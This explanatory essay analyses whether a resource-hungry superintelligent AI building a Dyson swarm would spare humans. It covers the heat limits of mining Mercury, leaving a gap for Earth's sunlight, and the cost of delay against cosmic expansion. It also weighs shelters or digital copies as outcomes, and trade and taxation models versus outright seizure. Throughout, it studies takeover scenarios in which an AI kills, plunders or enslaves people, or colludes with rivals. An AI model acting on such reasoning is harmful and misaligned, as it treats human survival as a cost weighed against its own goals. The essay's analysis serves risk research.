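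The easiest way to shorten the doubling time is to shorten the five years allowed for processing and placement. With the other inputs unchanged, the swarm would double every ten weeks if processing and placement took one year, and every 12 days if they took a month. Armstrong and Sandberg chose five years to be cautious, so a superintelligence might well be faster, provided that nothing else slowed it down.

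A swarm would capture only a tiny share of the Sun's output if its energy weren't used to build more collectors. Smith (2022), in *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson*, proposed building 5.5 billion satellites on Mars and launching them into orbit around the planet. Within fifty years they would generate 18.35 terawatts, as much as humanity used in 2019. That is about 5 parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output. (Smith's abstract also mentions 0.74 to 2.77 percent of the Sun's output, which can't be the same quantity.) Smith's plan and Armstrong and Sandberg's both take a few decades, but their results differ by a factor of more than a trillion because Armstrong and Sandberg use all the energy from their collectors for more mining, while Smith's satellites mainly supply people.

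### Trouble on Mercury

The engineering objections are about getting that much power onto one small planet.

One critic argued that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics. Mirrors can't make a target hotter than the surface of the Sun, which limits how much sunlight they can focus on Mercury. The critic put this limit at about 10¹⁵ watts, but the critic's own formula gives about 5 × 10²¹ watts. Even the corrected limit is less than a hundredth of the power the mine uses near the end, so the objection would be serious if the plan relied on mirrors to heat the planet.

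Sandberg replied that the limit on mirrors doesn't apply, because the collectors first convert sunlight into electricity and then beam the power to Mercury as something like microwaves. The conversion wastes some energy, but it avoids the limit for the same reason that a furnace running on solar electricity can in principle get hotter than the Sun. The 2013 text mentions large mirrors, but they focus light onto engines at the collectors. I think Sandberg is right.

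Getting rid of the heat is harder. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* checks the plan using the same kind of heat balance that limits industry on Earth. If Mercury received the Sun's whole output as heat, its surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The plan never sends Mercury that much, but in our reconstruction the surface still has to reach nearly 20,000 kelvin by the end, more than three times as hot as the Sun's surface. The most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 kelvin.

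The post concludes that the mine would reach its heat limit after around two decades, and that finishing the job would then take decades to millennia more. If half the energy ends up as heat, as the post assumes, we get about 50 years for a surface at 4,000 kelvin, 840 years at 2,000 and 13,000 years at 1,000. These times could be up to nine times as long if only a tenth of the energy goes to lifting, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

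The post describes many ways around the limit, including tungsten barges floating on lava, but presents most of them as unlikely to work. Its better suggestions are to make lighter collectors, so the AI needs much less of Mercury, or to switch to asteroids when Mercury gets too hot, since thousands of small bodies have far more surface to radiate heat from. Sandberg accepts that heat could slow a mine concentrated in one place, and he now also prefers lighter collectors, made of foil so thin that the pressure of sunlight holds it up. A swarm of these would need only the largest asteroids and could be built without mining Mercury.

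The weight of the collectors matters a great deal. Suppose the AI stays on Mercury, keeps the surface at 1,000 kelvin, and loses nine-tenths of the power there as heat. The table, calculated for this reference, shows how long the mine would need once it was running at that limit.

| Collector | Weight per square meter | 1 percent of daylight gone after | Full sphere after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron sheet, half a millimeter | 3.92 kilograms | 2,000 years | 120,000 years |
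| Film a thousandth of a millimeter thick, with struts | 24 grams | 12 years | 1,200 years |
| Foil that sunlight can hold up | 1.5 grams | 9 months | 76 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg thought a film with struts was the most likely design, but they based their estimate on the heavier iron sheet. The 31-year figure therefore combines a pessimistic assumption about weight with an optimistic one about heat, and the two partly cancel. I treat it only as a sign that a timescale of decades is possible.

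Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought carefully about how good AIs might become, but not about how hard particular technologies will be to build. That criticism applies here, since nobody has published a detailed design for the mine, and the dispute over its heat has taken place mostly in blog posts and comment threads.

### The hole

An AI could keep Earth lit by leaving a hole in the swarm. Yudkowsky estimates that the AI would give up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sunlight it could collect, which is the share that reaches Earth. That figure is right for the light Earth catches, but the hole would have to take up a much larger share of the swarm, because light reaches Earth from the Sun's whole disk rather than from a single point.

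The Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth. Light from every part of its disc converges on us, and a collector that blocks the left edge of the Sun dims the day just as surely as one that blocks the middle. The light on its way to Earth therefore fills a tapering cone that is as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. At a distance d from the Sun, measured as a fraction of the distance to Earth, its radius is

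r = R_Sun × (1 − d) + R_Earth × d

Mercury is at d = 0.387 on average, which makes r about 429,000 kilometers. The gap is then 858,000 kilometers across, more than twice the distance from Earth to the Moon, and takes up 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the sphere. That is 30,000 times the share Earth catches. (A swarm closer to Earth would need a smaller gap. At nine-tenths of the way, it would be 8 parts in 100 million.)

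The gap also has to move to stay between the Sun and Earth. Earth orbits the Sun once a year and a collector at Mercury's distance orbits in 88 days, so collectors keep crossing the line between the Sun and Earth. If each collector can turn edge-on as it crosses, it blocks almost no sunlight. The longest crossing would take less than seven hours, and a collector orbiting in Earth's plane would have to turn only once every 116 days.

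Collectors that can't turn or move aside would have to stay out of a band around the sphere wide enough to cover Earth's position at any time of year. The band is as wide as the gap and takes up 0.74 percent of the sphere. Treating the Sun as a point, as at least one estimate from 2026 does, would give a band of only 0.004 percent, which would let through less than 1 percent of normal daylight.

No ordinary orbit avoids the band, though. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane that passes through the Sun, so it crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on each trip unless it stays in that plane. A swarm also needs orbits at a wide range of tilts to collect light in all directions, according to work by the astronomer Lacki described in Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025). *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) mentions an exception for very light collectors, which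 light pressure can hold in orbits displaced above or below the Sun. The planes of these orbits would be parallel, so the AI could leave out the ones in the middle.

Keeping the gap open would take continual work. Lacki's *Ground to Dust* (2025) finds that untended swarms drift and collide. Inside the orbit of Venus, the main disturbance for thin collectors is the small push they get from radiating heat unevenly. An AI in a hurry would build thin collectors close to the Sun. If it stopped tending them, stray collectors and debris would begin to cross the gap, and Earth's daylight would flicker and fade.

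Most of the light that passes through the gap misses Earth, and the AI could recover it. For a moving gap, a disc of collectors that kept pace with Earth just beyond it would catch nearly all the light, with about 0.04 percent of the main sphere's area. For a fixed band, the AI could build a ring just outside Earth's orbit, with about an eighth of the sphere's area because the light spreads out as it travels (both areas calculated for this reference). The AI would then lose little more light than Yudkowsky's figure, but it would have to build and maintain the extra collectors.

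### Why a hole may not be enough

*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) treats a Dyson sphere as a competitor of life on Earth because the sphere uses the Sun's energy before it reaches us. This account leaves out what happens to the energy afterward. Unless the AI stores the energy or sends it out of the solar system, the collectors emit nearly all of it as infrared, some of which reaches Earth.

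A full sphere of collectors at Mercury's distance that radiated its waste heat evenly in all directions would send Earth up to 340 watts per square meter of infrared, averaged over day and night. Earth now absorbs 238 watts per square meter of sunlight. We would live in permanent darkness, but not necessarily in deep cold. If the sphere had a hole that let our normal sunlight through, we would get the infrared as well.

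The table shows the average surface temperature in each case, calculated for this reference. Today's average is about 15 degrees Celsius. The lower figures in the last column assume that the infrared warms the air high up, and the higher figures assume that it warms the surface as effectively as sunlight does.

| What the AI does with the energy | No hole | Hole for Earth |
|---|---|---|
| All of it becomes heat in the swarm | dark, about 5 degrees | sunlit, 64 to 86 degrees |
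| A third leaves the solar system in other forms | dark, about −22 degrees | sunlit, 50 to 67 degrees |
| No waste heat reaches Earth | dark, eventually below −200 degrees | sunlit, about 15 degrees |

So if the swarm only left a hole for sunlight, people could die of heat instead of darkness. Yudkowsky partly accounts for this by asking for sunlight "not transformed to infrared", but his estimate of what the superintelligence would give up counts only the light. The table also shows that while the swarm is still growing, infrared from collectors that radiate evenly would at first replace much of the heat lost with the sunlight. Crops would then fail for lack of light before the cold set in.

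An AI that wanted to spare Earth could do so in several ways. It could point its radiators away from the plane of Earth's orbit, though they would then need to be larger or hotter to lose the same heat. It could also put up a shade. Seen from Earth in infrared, the swarm would be a glowing disc about 46 degrees across with the Sun in the middle, so a shade 100,000 kilometers away would have to be about 100,000 kilometers wide to cover it. That is only about one five-millionth of the swarm's area. The shade's center would have to let daylight through but block infrared, as the coating on modern window glass does. Since the shade wouldn't be in a natural orbit, the AI would have to keep pushing it back into place.

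### Collectors beyond Earth

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but it could still heat the planet. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) found that only a sphere larger than Earth's orbit could let life persist on Earth while staying cool enough for its solar panels to work well, and only if the sphere were incomplete. A complete sphere outside Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

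A closed sphere around the Sun and Earth would heat the Earth from every direction, in addition to the sunlight it already receives. The sphere would have to be hot to radiate the Sun's whole output from its outer surface, and its inner wall would be about as hot. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) gives a temperature of about 400 kelvin, or 127 degrees Celsius, for a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun. Earth itself stays much cooler at that distance because it radiates from four times the area that catches sunlight, while the sphere's outer surface has the same area as the inner surface that catches sunlight.

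Peters's alternative is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, in the inner part of the asteroid belt, which would warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22 percent of a sphere around the Sun at that distance. The often repeated figure of 4 percent of the Sun's energy refers to the electricity the swarm would produce, and it would catch several times more light than that. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about two-fifths of the mass of Mercury, and would supply nearly 800 billion times as much power as humanity uses now.

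An AI could therefore become unimaginably rich without ruining Earth. But going from Peters's partial swarm to a complete one takes only a little over two more doublings. If the swarm doubled every year, Earth would go from a climate like the one we already expect this century to an uninhabitable one in about two years. (pv magazine also reports that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit "would not endanger life on Earth", which is true only if it stops at about this point.)

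The partial swarm warms Earth so little partly because Peters gives its panels a black outer side, which radiates heat into space. We calculate that if the panels radiated equally from both sides, Earth would warm by 5 to 8 degrees instead of less than 3.

Coating the inner wall of a closed sphere to emit very little infrared wouldn't keep the Earth cool, because the infrared would bounce around inside until it was as intense as in any oven at the wall's temperature. The AI would have to leave gaps for the infrared to escape, refrigerate the inner wall, or build the sphere so far out that the wall was cold. By the heat balance we used for waste heat on the ground, a full sphere would have to be nearly 12 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, beyond Saturn, to limit Earth's warming to 3 degrees. With panels as thick as Peters's, it would take about three Earth masses of silicon, more than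 all the rocky planets together contain.

A shade would let the AI build closer in, but only up to a point, because a shade can't block heat that arrives from every side and can only offset it by removing sunlight. If it removed half the sunlight, which might still let crops grow, a full sphere could sit about 3.4 times as far from the Sun as Earth, at the outer edge of the asteroid belt, without warming us. At 2.13 times Earth's distance, the infrared from a full sphere would be about 300 watts per square meter, more than all the sunlight Earth absorbs, so even blocking all sunlight would not offset the heat.

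A shade that blocks about 4 percent of sunlight would cancel the 3 degrees of warming from Peters's partial swarm. According to a study reported in Physics Today, blocking 1.8 percent would take at least 10 billion kilograms of dust between Earth and the Sun, about what one open-pit mine produces in a year. Blocking 4 percent would take a little over twice as much dust, or about 2 parts in 10 trillion of the mass of the silicon in the swarm.

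## Price what sparing humans would cost

An AI could keep people alive by shading the Earth, aiming its waste heat elsewhere and halting its swarm early, but it would give up a share of its eventual resources. Christiano's guess of a billionth to a trillionth and Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 parts in 10 billion are similar in size but measure different losses. Yudkowsky's figure is a share of one star's light, while Christiano's is mostly lost time, set against everything an AI could ever reach.

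The cost has two parts. People go on using some matter and energy (or the AI uses some to protect them), and the rest of the AI's plans may start later than they could have. As long as both parts are small, they add up:

cost of sparing ≈ s + λt

Here s is the share of the AI's eventual resources that goes to people, t is the delay in years, and λ is the share of its future resources that the AI loses for each year of delay.

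### What people would use

Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. That is about 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, but it covers only the energy people get from food, and growing the food takes far more. The table, calculated for this reference, gives some more generous allowances. It assumes that computers can run a copied mind on 20 watts, the power a brain uses, and that 1 percent of the electricity used by grow lamps ends up as energy in food.

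| What the AI leaves to people | Terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Power for 8 billion copied minds | 0.16 | 4 parts in 10¹⁶ |
| Power for 8 billion bodies | 0.8 | 2 parts in 10¹⁵ |
| All the energy humanity uses now | 20 | 5 parts in 10¹⁴ |
| Food for everyone, grown under lamps | 80 | 2 parts in 10¹³ |
| Sunlight on today's cropland | 3,200 | 8 parts in 10¹² |
| All of Earth's daylight | 170,000 | 4.5 parts in 10¹⁰ |

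The last row holds only if the AI recovers the light that passes through the hole in its swarm and misses the Earth.

The choice of row hardly matters to an AI that can leave the solar system. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a civilization starting from here could still affect about 20 billion galaxies, containing 10²¹ to 10²³ stars. If the AI gave people the whole Sun forever, it would lose at most one star in 10²¹.

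### What a year is worth

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light leaving Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. It can still reach those within 16.5 billion light-years, but that radius shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so we lose about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion of the reachable volume each year. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies. The proportion is nearly the same for any probe faster than about 2 percent of the speed of light.

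| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 part in 44 trillion | 0.0003 |
| 1 day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion | 0.008 |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion | 3 |
| 5 years | 1 part in 1 billion | 15 |

(Calculated for this reference from Ord's rate.)

Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second. Leaving people the Sun forever would lose an AI no more than a delay of a thousandth of a second would, whereas a month's delay would lose it at least 17 billion stars. This is why Christiano thinks the time an AI would save by killing people outweighs everything else it would gain. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that the slowdown is probably "the dominant effect from a resource perspective". *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans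 be a negligible expense?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimistic book, also argues that refusing to use up the Earth would delay an AI while galaxies slip out of reach.

Ord's rate is fairly solid. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* gets about one part in 10 billion a year from a much cruder argument. The universe has lasted some 10 billion years, so it probably isn't decaying much faster than that rate.

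The main uncertainty is dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Ord assumes its density stays constant. If it grows instead, the expansion could eventually tear galaxies apart, and an AI would have much more reason to hurry. If it fades enough, there may be no limit to how many galaxies a patient AI could reach.

The gains from waiting can also offset the losses. Ord notes that a year's delay would be worth it if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. If an AI planned to spend that year improving its probes anyway, and didn't need the Earth for the work, it would lose little more by leaving the Earth livable in the meantime.

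### How long the AI would have to wait

Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable enough for humans to survive would delay an AI by more like a month than a year. He adds that the delay would be hours or days if AI took off much more suddenly, a view he associates with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and finds implausible. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Neither derives these numbers, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort".

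The heat limits on Earth offer a rough check. Industry warms the surface by 1 degree at about 1,700 terawatts, and its heat equals all the sunlight that Earth absorbs at about 121,000. Between the two lie 6.2 doublings, which an AI that ignored people could complete on the ground and an AI that preserved the Earth would have to complete in space. If growth is equally fast in both places, preserving the Earth costs almost no time. Suppose instead that industry in space takes twice as long to double. The AI then loses 6.2 of its doubling times on the ground. With a doubling time of one month that is about half a year, or one part in 10 billion of the reachable universe. With a doubling time of one year it is 6.2 years, or one part in 800 million. (All calculated for this reference, on the assumption that a factory in space is as useful for building more factories as one on Earth.)

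An AI that reached the limit before it could make chips and machine tools from lunar rock would also have to wait until it could. A two-year wait would add 4 parts in 10 billion to what it would lose by sparing humans.

The calculation also explains Christiano's remark about hours or days. Most of the delay scales with the AI's doubling time, so the faster an AI grows, the less it loses by going around us. Someone who expects factories to double every day should expect people to be in danger very soon, and should also expect the AI to lose the least by sparing them.

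### The Earth, shelters or copies

"Keeping humans alive" covers very different outcomes, and Greenblatt ranks three of them by cost.

Preserving the Earth, in the sense of avoiding catastrophic environmental damage, would take the most resources. He still expects it to take less than a billionth of what the AI eventually has. At Ord's rate, a billionth corresponds to a delay of five years. In the example above, the delay is well under five years with monthly doublings and slightly over with yearly doublings.

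The AI would give up less by keeping people in shelters than by keeping the outdoors habitable. It would need to hold back its industry only until everyone was indoors, and could then boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere. Suppose a shelter takes 100 tonnes of material per person, or 800 billion tonnes for everybody. People now extract about 100 billion tonnes a year. An industry that had grown 520-fold, to the level that warms the Earth by 6 degrees, could supply the material for the shelters in less than six days.

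Moving everyone could take longer. The world's airlines carry about 5 billion passengers a year, so they would need 19 months to move 8 billion people. A fleet 20 times as large would need about one month. These figures were calculated for this reference and ignore anyone who refuses to go. A month seems about right for shelters, though building them where people already live could be quicker.

Keeping people as digital copies would take the fewest resources. Greenblatt suggests that scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, or less. A trillionth corresponds to a delay of less than two days, which leaves very little time to scan 8 billion brains unless the AI starts while its factories are still growing.

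Many people would call scanning and copying a person's mind death, because the scan might well destroy the brain and what carried on afterwards would be something that remembers being that person. If the scan left the original unharmed and the copy woke up next door, few people would agree to be killed on the grounds that their copy was doing fine. Others think that a mind is a pattern and that whatever continues the pattern continues the person. Greenblatt counts copying as death only if the person didn't consent and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection.

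The AI could also keep the files and never run them, which for the people concerned would be no different from being dead. A forecast that "humanity survives" because survival would take so few resources may therefore mean eight billion people on a green planet, eight billion people in an enclosed shelter while the sea boils outside, or an archive of files. The one-trillionth figure applies only to the archive and to running copies, though people sometimes quote it as if it covered preserving the planet.

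### An AI in a hurry

All these prices assume an AI that doesn't mind when it gets what it wants. A discount rate adds directly to λ, and Ord's rate is so small that almost any discount rate swamps it. At 5 percent a year, a month's delay costs

1 − 1.05^(−1/12) ≈ 0.4 percent

of all the value still to come. That is about 240 million times what the expansion of the universe takes in the same month. The table, calculated for this reference, covers a wider range.

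| Discount rate per year | Cost of a day | Cost of a month | Cost of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| 0.0012 percent | 1 in 30 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 83,000 |
| 1 percent | 0.003 percent | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.013 percent | 0.4 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent | 3.3 percent | 33 percent |

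The second row is there because Greenblatt says that a very small motive to keep people alive might not be enough if a month's delay made the AI lose much more than a millionth of the value it could otherwise get. A discount rate of about a thousandth of a percent a year would produce a loss of one millionth. Human investors routinely use rates thousands of times higher, though it's unclear why an AI's rate should resemble theirs.

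An impatient AI also places less value on resources it can only use later. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, 10²² stars a thousand years from now are worth only six or seven stars today. The distant galaxies that made Earth look so small therefore add almost nothing, and the AI's decision depends mostly on what it can use in the first few centuries, starting with the planet where its factories are.

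An AI that doesn't dislike delay in itself may still act as if it were impatient, because waiting is risky. Suppose each year of waiting carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that something destroys the AI or a rival displaces it. A month's delay then loses about 8 millionths of the expected value, which is 500,000 times the loss from cosmic expansion over that month. Greenblatt does find impatient AIs somewhat reassuring. They have less reason to attempt a slow takeover, since much of the value would be gone by the time they finished, and more reason to accept a deal.

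### An AI with rivals

Ord's rate measures the combined loss to everyone from delay. One AI among several can lose far more, because others take what it was too slow to claim. Christiano observes that going a couple of days faster gives AIs as a whole almost nothing but can give one of them a much larger share.

Suppose two equally large AIs grow at the same rate and finally divide everything in proportion to their size. If one of them pauses for a time d while both have a doubling time T, its share falls from one half to

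1 / (1 + 2^(d/T))

With monthly doublings, a month's pause cuts the share from 50 percent to 33 percent, so the AI loses a third of all it would have had. With weekly doublings, a two-day pause leaves it 45 percent, and a month's pause leaves it 5 percent. (These examples, calculated for this reference, leave out war, in which the slower AI might lose everything.)

If both AIs pause for the month, their shares stay equal and each loses only one part in 60 billion. The large loss comes from their failure to agree. So Greenblatt lists an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate among the cases where an AI's slight wish to keep people alive would not save them.

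### An AI that stays close to home

For an AI that never leaves Earth, preserving the planet would take far more of its resources than merely keeping people alive. If it kept warming to 1 degree, it could run only 1,700 terawatts of industry on fuel instead of 121,000, giving up nearly 99 percent of its power. Sheltering people and growing their food under lamps would take 80 terawatts, or 0.07 percent. For an AI that could spread to billions of galaxies, the difference between the two options is only a matter of months or years.

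An AI that stays in the solar system is an intermediate case. The Sun has about 5 billion years of hydrogen burning left, so each year of delay would lose such an AI roughly one part in 5 billion of the remaining light, which happens to match Ord's figure for galaxies. But leaving Earth its daylight would mean giving up 4.5 parts in 10 billion, as much as the AI would lose by delaying more than two years. The resources left to humans can therefore easily matter more than the delay, and Christiano's ranking no longer holds. If the AI is short of rock instead of light, sparing Earth looks like an even greater loss, because Earth holds about half the rock in the inner solar system.

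### A small share of a very large amount

Readers of Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued over whether a tiny share is the right thing to measure. One commenter replied that even a billionth of the reachable universe is an entire galaxy. The commenter added that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources however much that turned out to be.

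They describe different agents, which we can distinguish with a little algebra. Let R be everything the AI could have, f what it would give up to spare humans, and k the value it places on human survival.

Suppose first that each star is worth as much to the AI as the last, so it values the outcome at R, plus k if people live. It spares them only if

k > fR

A month's delay would lose this AI between 17 billion and 1.7 trillion stars, so it would accept the delay only if it valued human survival at between 2 and 200 stars per person. f is small, but R is so large that the absolute loss is still high, and the decision depends on that loss.

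Now suppose that each doubling of its resources is worth the same to the AI as the one before, so it values the outcome at ln R, plus k if people live. Losing a small share f lowers ln R by about f, so it spares people if

k > f

Because R cancels out, a month's delay loses this AI one part in 60 billion whether it owns one galaxy or all of them. Greenblatt's figures are the right ones to use for this AI.

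If an AI's satisfaction levels off, as with the one that is nearly content with $1,000, even a large absolute loss barely matters to it once it is rich. A very small k is then enough, as long as the AI faces no risk of losing what it already has.

Some agents don't weigh things up this way. Greenblatt remarks that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, and a month's delay loses only a quarter of one. Ord (2020) also treats delay in relative terms in *The precipice*, though he is discussing humanity's own plans when he says of the galaxies lost each year that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". That is reasonable advice for people deciding whether to hurry, because the same universe is at stake whether or not they do, but we can't infer from it how many stars a machine would give up to spare us.

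Much of the doubt that an AI would spare humans, even if doing so took few resources, comes from assuming the first kind of agent. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement says that an AI would leave people 800 gigawatts, more than a fifth of the electricity the world now generates, only if it cared more about that result than about anything else it could do with the power. That reasoning is correct for an AI that counts every watt equally.

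An exactly indifferent AI has k = 0 and fails both tests, however small f is.

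## Ask whether anything would make the AI pay

If an AI can always use more resources and places no value on people, then sparing them loses it something and gains it nothing, so it won't give up even a billionth of what it could have. Anyone who argues that people would survive because sparing them takes so few resources still has to explain why the AI would give up any at all.

Even an exactly indifferent AI would have a reason to spare people if they had something to sell it, or if someone else who wants humans to live paid it to. The AI might also care about people slightly, but then it wouldn't be exactly indifferent.

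### What the $77 shows

In an essay that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) reposted, Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, who won't send you $77 of his $170 billion, to show that a low price isn't in itself a reason to pay. He claims only that a powerful mind won't, by default, give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in, not that Arnault has never done any good. Random generosity wouldn't help either. If Arnault gave $77 at a time to whatever came to mind, he would be broke after 2.2 billion gifts, and far more than 2.2 billion things cost $77.

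This argument is enough to refute the claim that a big solar system makes us safe. People also quote it as a prediction that an AI would refuse to give up the resources we need, but it supports that much less well, because we would need to know whether the AI has any interest in people. Humanity would also be a less arbitrary recipient of a gift than one of billions of things that cost $77, because it would have built the AI, written most of what the AI learned from and dealt with it every day.

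The sum could also be smaller. For an AI that can reach other galaxies, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion, which for Arnault would be $2.83. The bottom of Christiano's range, a trillionth, would be 17 cents. But Arnault wouldn't send you even 17 cents if he had no interest at all in how you were doing.

### Selling the AI something

Perhaps people could earn the $77. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo cookie for that price. It would work only if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77 and couldn't get one for less from anyone else, and the second condition is the harder one to meet.

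Economists have a well-known reply, David Ricardo's early nineteenth-century law of comparative advantage. Under this law, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
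| For 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| For 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9 hours, while Sylvania makes only hot dogs, 45 of them. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. A hot dog takes Freedonia as long to make as 2.25 buns, but takes Sylvania only as long as 1.5. Both gain at any exchange rate between those two, and here they trade at two buns per hot dog.

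Freedonia, the stronger country, saves one hour by trading. Suppose Freedonia can copy its workers, as an AI could, and each copy can live on whatever supports one Sylvanian. If Freedonia gets rid of the Sylvanians and replaces them with copies, it gains 50 hours of Freedonian labor, enough for almost 58 more hot dogs and 58 more buns (calculated for this reference). Trading would be better for Freedonia only if conquest and copying took more than 49 of those 50 hours.

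Ricardo's law is correct. But as the LessWrong post *Comparative advantage and AI* points out, it compares trading with being left alone, and it doesn't rule out that one side could gain even more by killing the other and taking its property. Yudkowsky mentions Native Americans, whose labor wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. A commenter on the post called it "wildly mistaken" to think that colonists hardly traded with Native Americans. The commenter is right, but the trade makes the precedent more worrying, because the colonists bought furs for generations and took the land anyway.

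People could starve even without violence. *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or a wage above any particular level. Suppose an AI uses 100 watts, the same as a human body, but does a thousand times as much work. It could do a person's work itself with a tenth of a watt, so it would never pay more than that for the person's labor, which is a thousandth of what their body needs. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* concludes that humans would then "have a comparative advantage only in theory", since the resources that keep them alive would produce more if they went to AIs.

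In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith makes the more hopeful argument that people can keep well-paid jobs, provided that something limits the number of AIs without limiting people, such as a shortage of chips or a law on how much land and energy data centers may use. Each AI's time is then valuable, so it makes sense to leave ordinary work to humans. Smith's reasoning is sound, and he recognizes the danger that AI might "gobble up all the land and energy", which he wants laws to prevent. But once people can no longer intervene, nobody can enforce such laws, and a shortage of chips lasts only until the AI has built more chip plants.

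Humans decline to trade with weaker creatures that could do useful work. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. One obvious obstacle is that nobody can explain the job to an ant. An AI could explain a job to us, so we would be in a better position to trade than ants.

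Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, partly a reply to the argument about ants, argues that this advantage would be temporary, because a capable enough AI stops trading with you once it can rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner or a drone that works without payment. He thinks we keep cows largely because we can't yet turn their contents into something more useful to us, and that their numbers may collapse when laboratories can grow meat.

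### A superintelligence that collects taxes

Thompson (2026) makes the most detailed case for trade in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives no weight to human welfare. The AI needs zinc, which humans own. In the first version of the model, governments can punish theft harshly enough that the AI prefers to buy the zinc. Thompson then removes humanity's protections one at a time.

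Suppose first that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people move what they can to a rival's territory, and its income falls. A patient AI therefore takes only part of what people have, and the rivals compete to take less.

Next, suppose that people have nowhere to go. The AI can seize everything now, for a gain of S, and then get only a small amount s in each later year, because ruined people produce very little. Or it can take a moderate tax of T every year and leave people enough that they keep working. If δ is what a unit of zinc next year is worth to the AI today, it prefers the tax when

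δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 100, s is 5 and T is 30, the AI taxes people when δ is at least 0.74, which means a discount rate below about 36 percent a year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient than that, since it has backups and no natural lifespan. He also warns that developers who build short-sighted AIs in the hope that they won't seek power may get AIs that plunder.

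In the most pessimistic version, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves no zinc to steal, so a moderately patient AI pays for it in advance. Thompson borrows this argument from research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa, whose victims traded with them on credit.

He concludes that full plunder would happen only if people couldn't punish the AI, they couldn't leave, and the AI was impatient. Even without full plunder, he says, the AI might still own people as slaves, and would then give them food, healthcare and education as far as this increased their output.

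The whole model depends on the AI wanting something that takes fewer resources to get from humans than to make. Thompson invokes comparative advantage in a footnote to defend this, arguing that the AI would leave the zinc to us because its thinking time would be better spent on interstellar engineering. But the Freedonia example shows that this argument holds only while the AI can't easily make more of itself.

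The model includes s, what the AI can take each year from people it has ruined, but leaves out r, what the AI could produce each year by working the mines and farmland itself. If r is larger than the tax, the AI does better by seizing everything, however patient it is, and more patience increases the advantage of seizure. If r is 40 and the other numbers stay the same, an AI with a δ of 0.9 values seizure at 460 and taxation at 300. With a δ of 0.99, it values them at 4,060 and 3,000 (calculated for this reference).

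r seems unlikely to stay below the tax for long. The cropland that feeds one person could supply about 80 kilowatts of solar electricity, so to be worth keeping, that person would have to hand over more each year than machines running on that power could make. Very few people do work that valuable even now.

The other protections fail for the same reason. Refusing to produce doesn't hurt an AI that can mine its own zinc, and people living at subsistence still take up the land. Moving to a rival's territory helps only if the rival has a use for people and the climate there is still bearable, but industrial heat spreads across the planet. Thompson acknowledges that the AIs might also collude.

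In his conclusion he briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from us. Such an AI would have little reason to steal, but its industry could still do great damage, and he suggests that humanity could bribe it to do less. It isn't clear what people could offer, since by assumption the AI doesn't need anything they make, and they would own things only as long as it let them. *Comparative advantage and AI* notes that when one side has no leverage, the other may offer it only a painless death in return for not fighting back.

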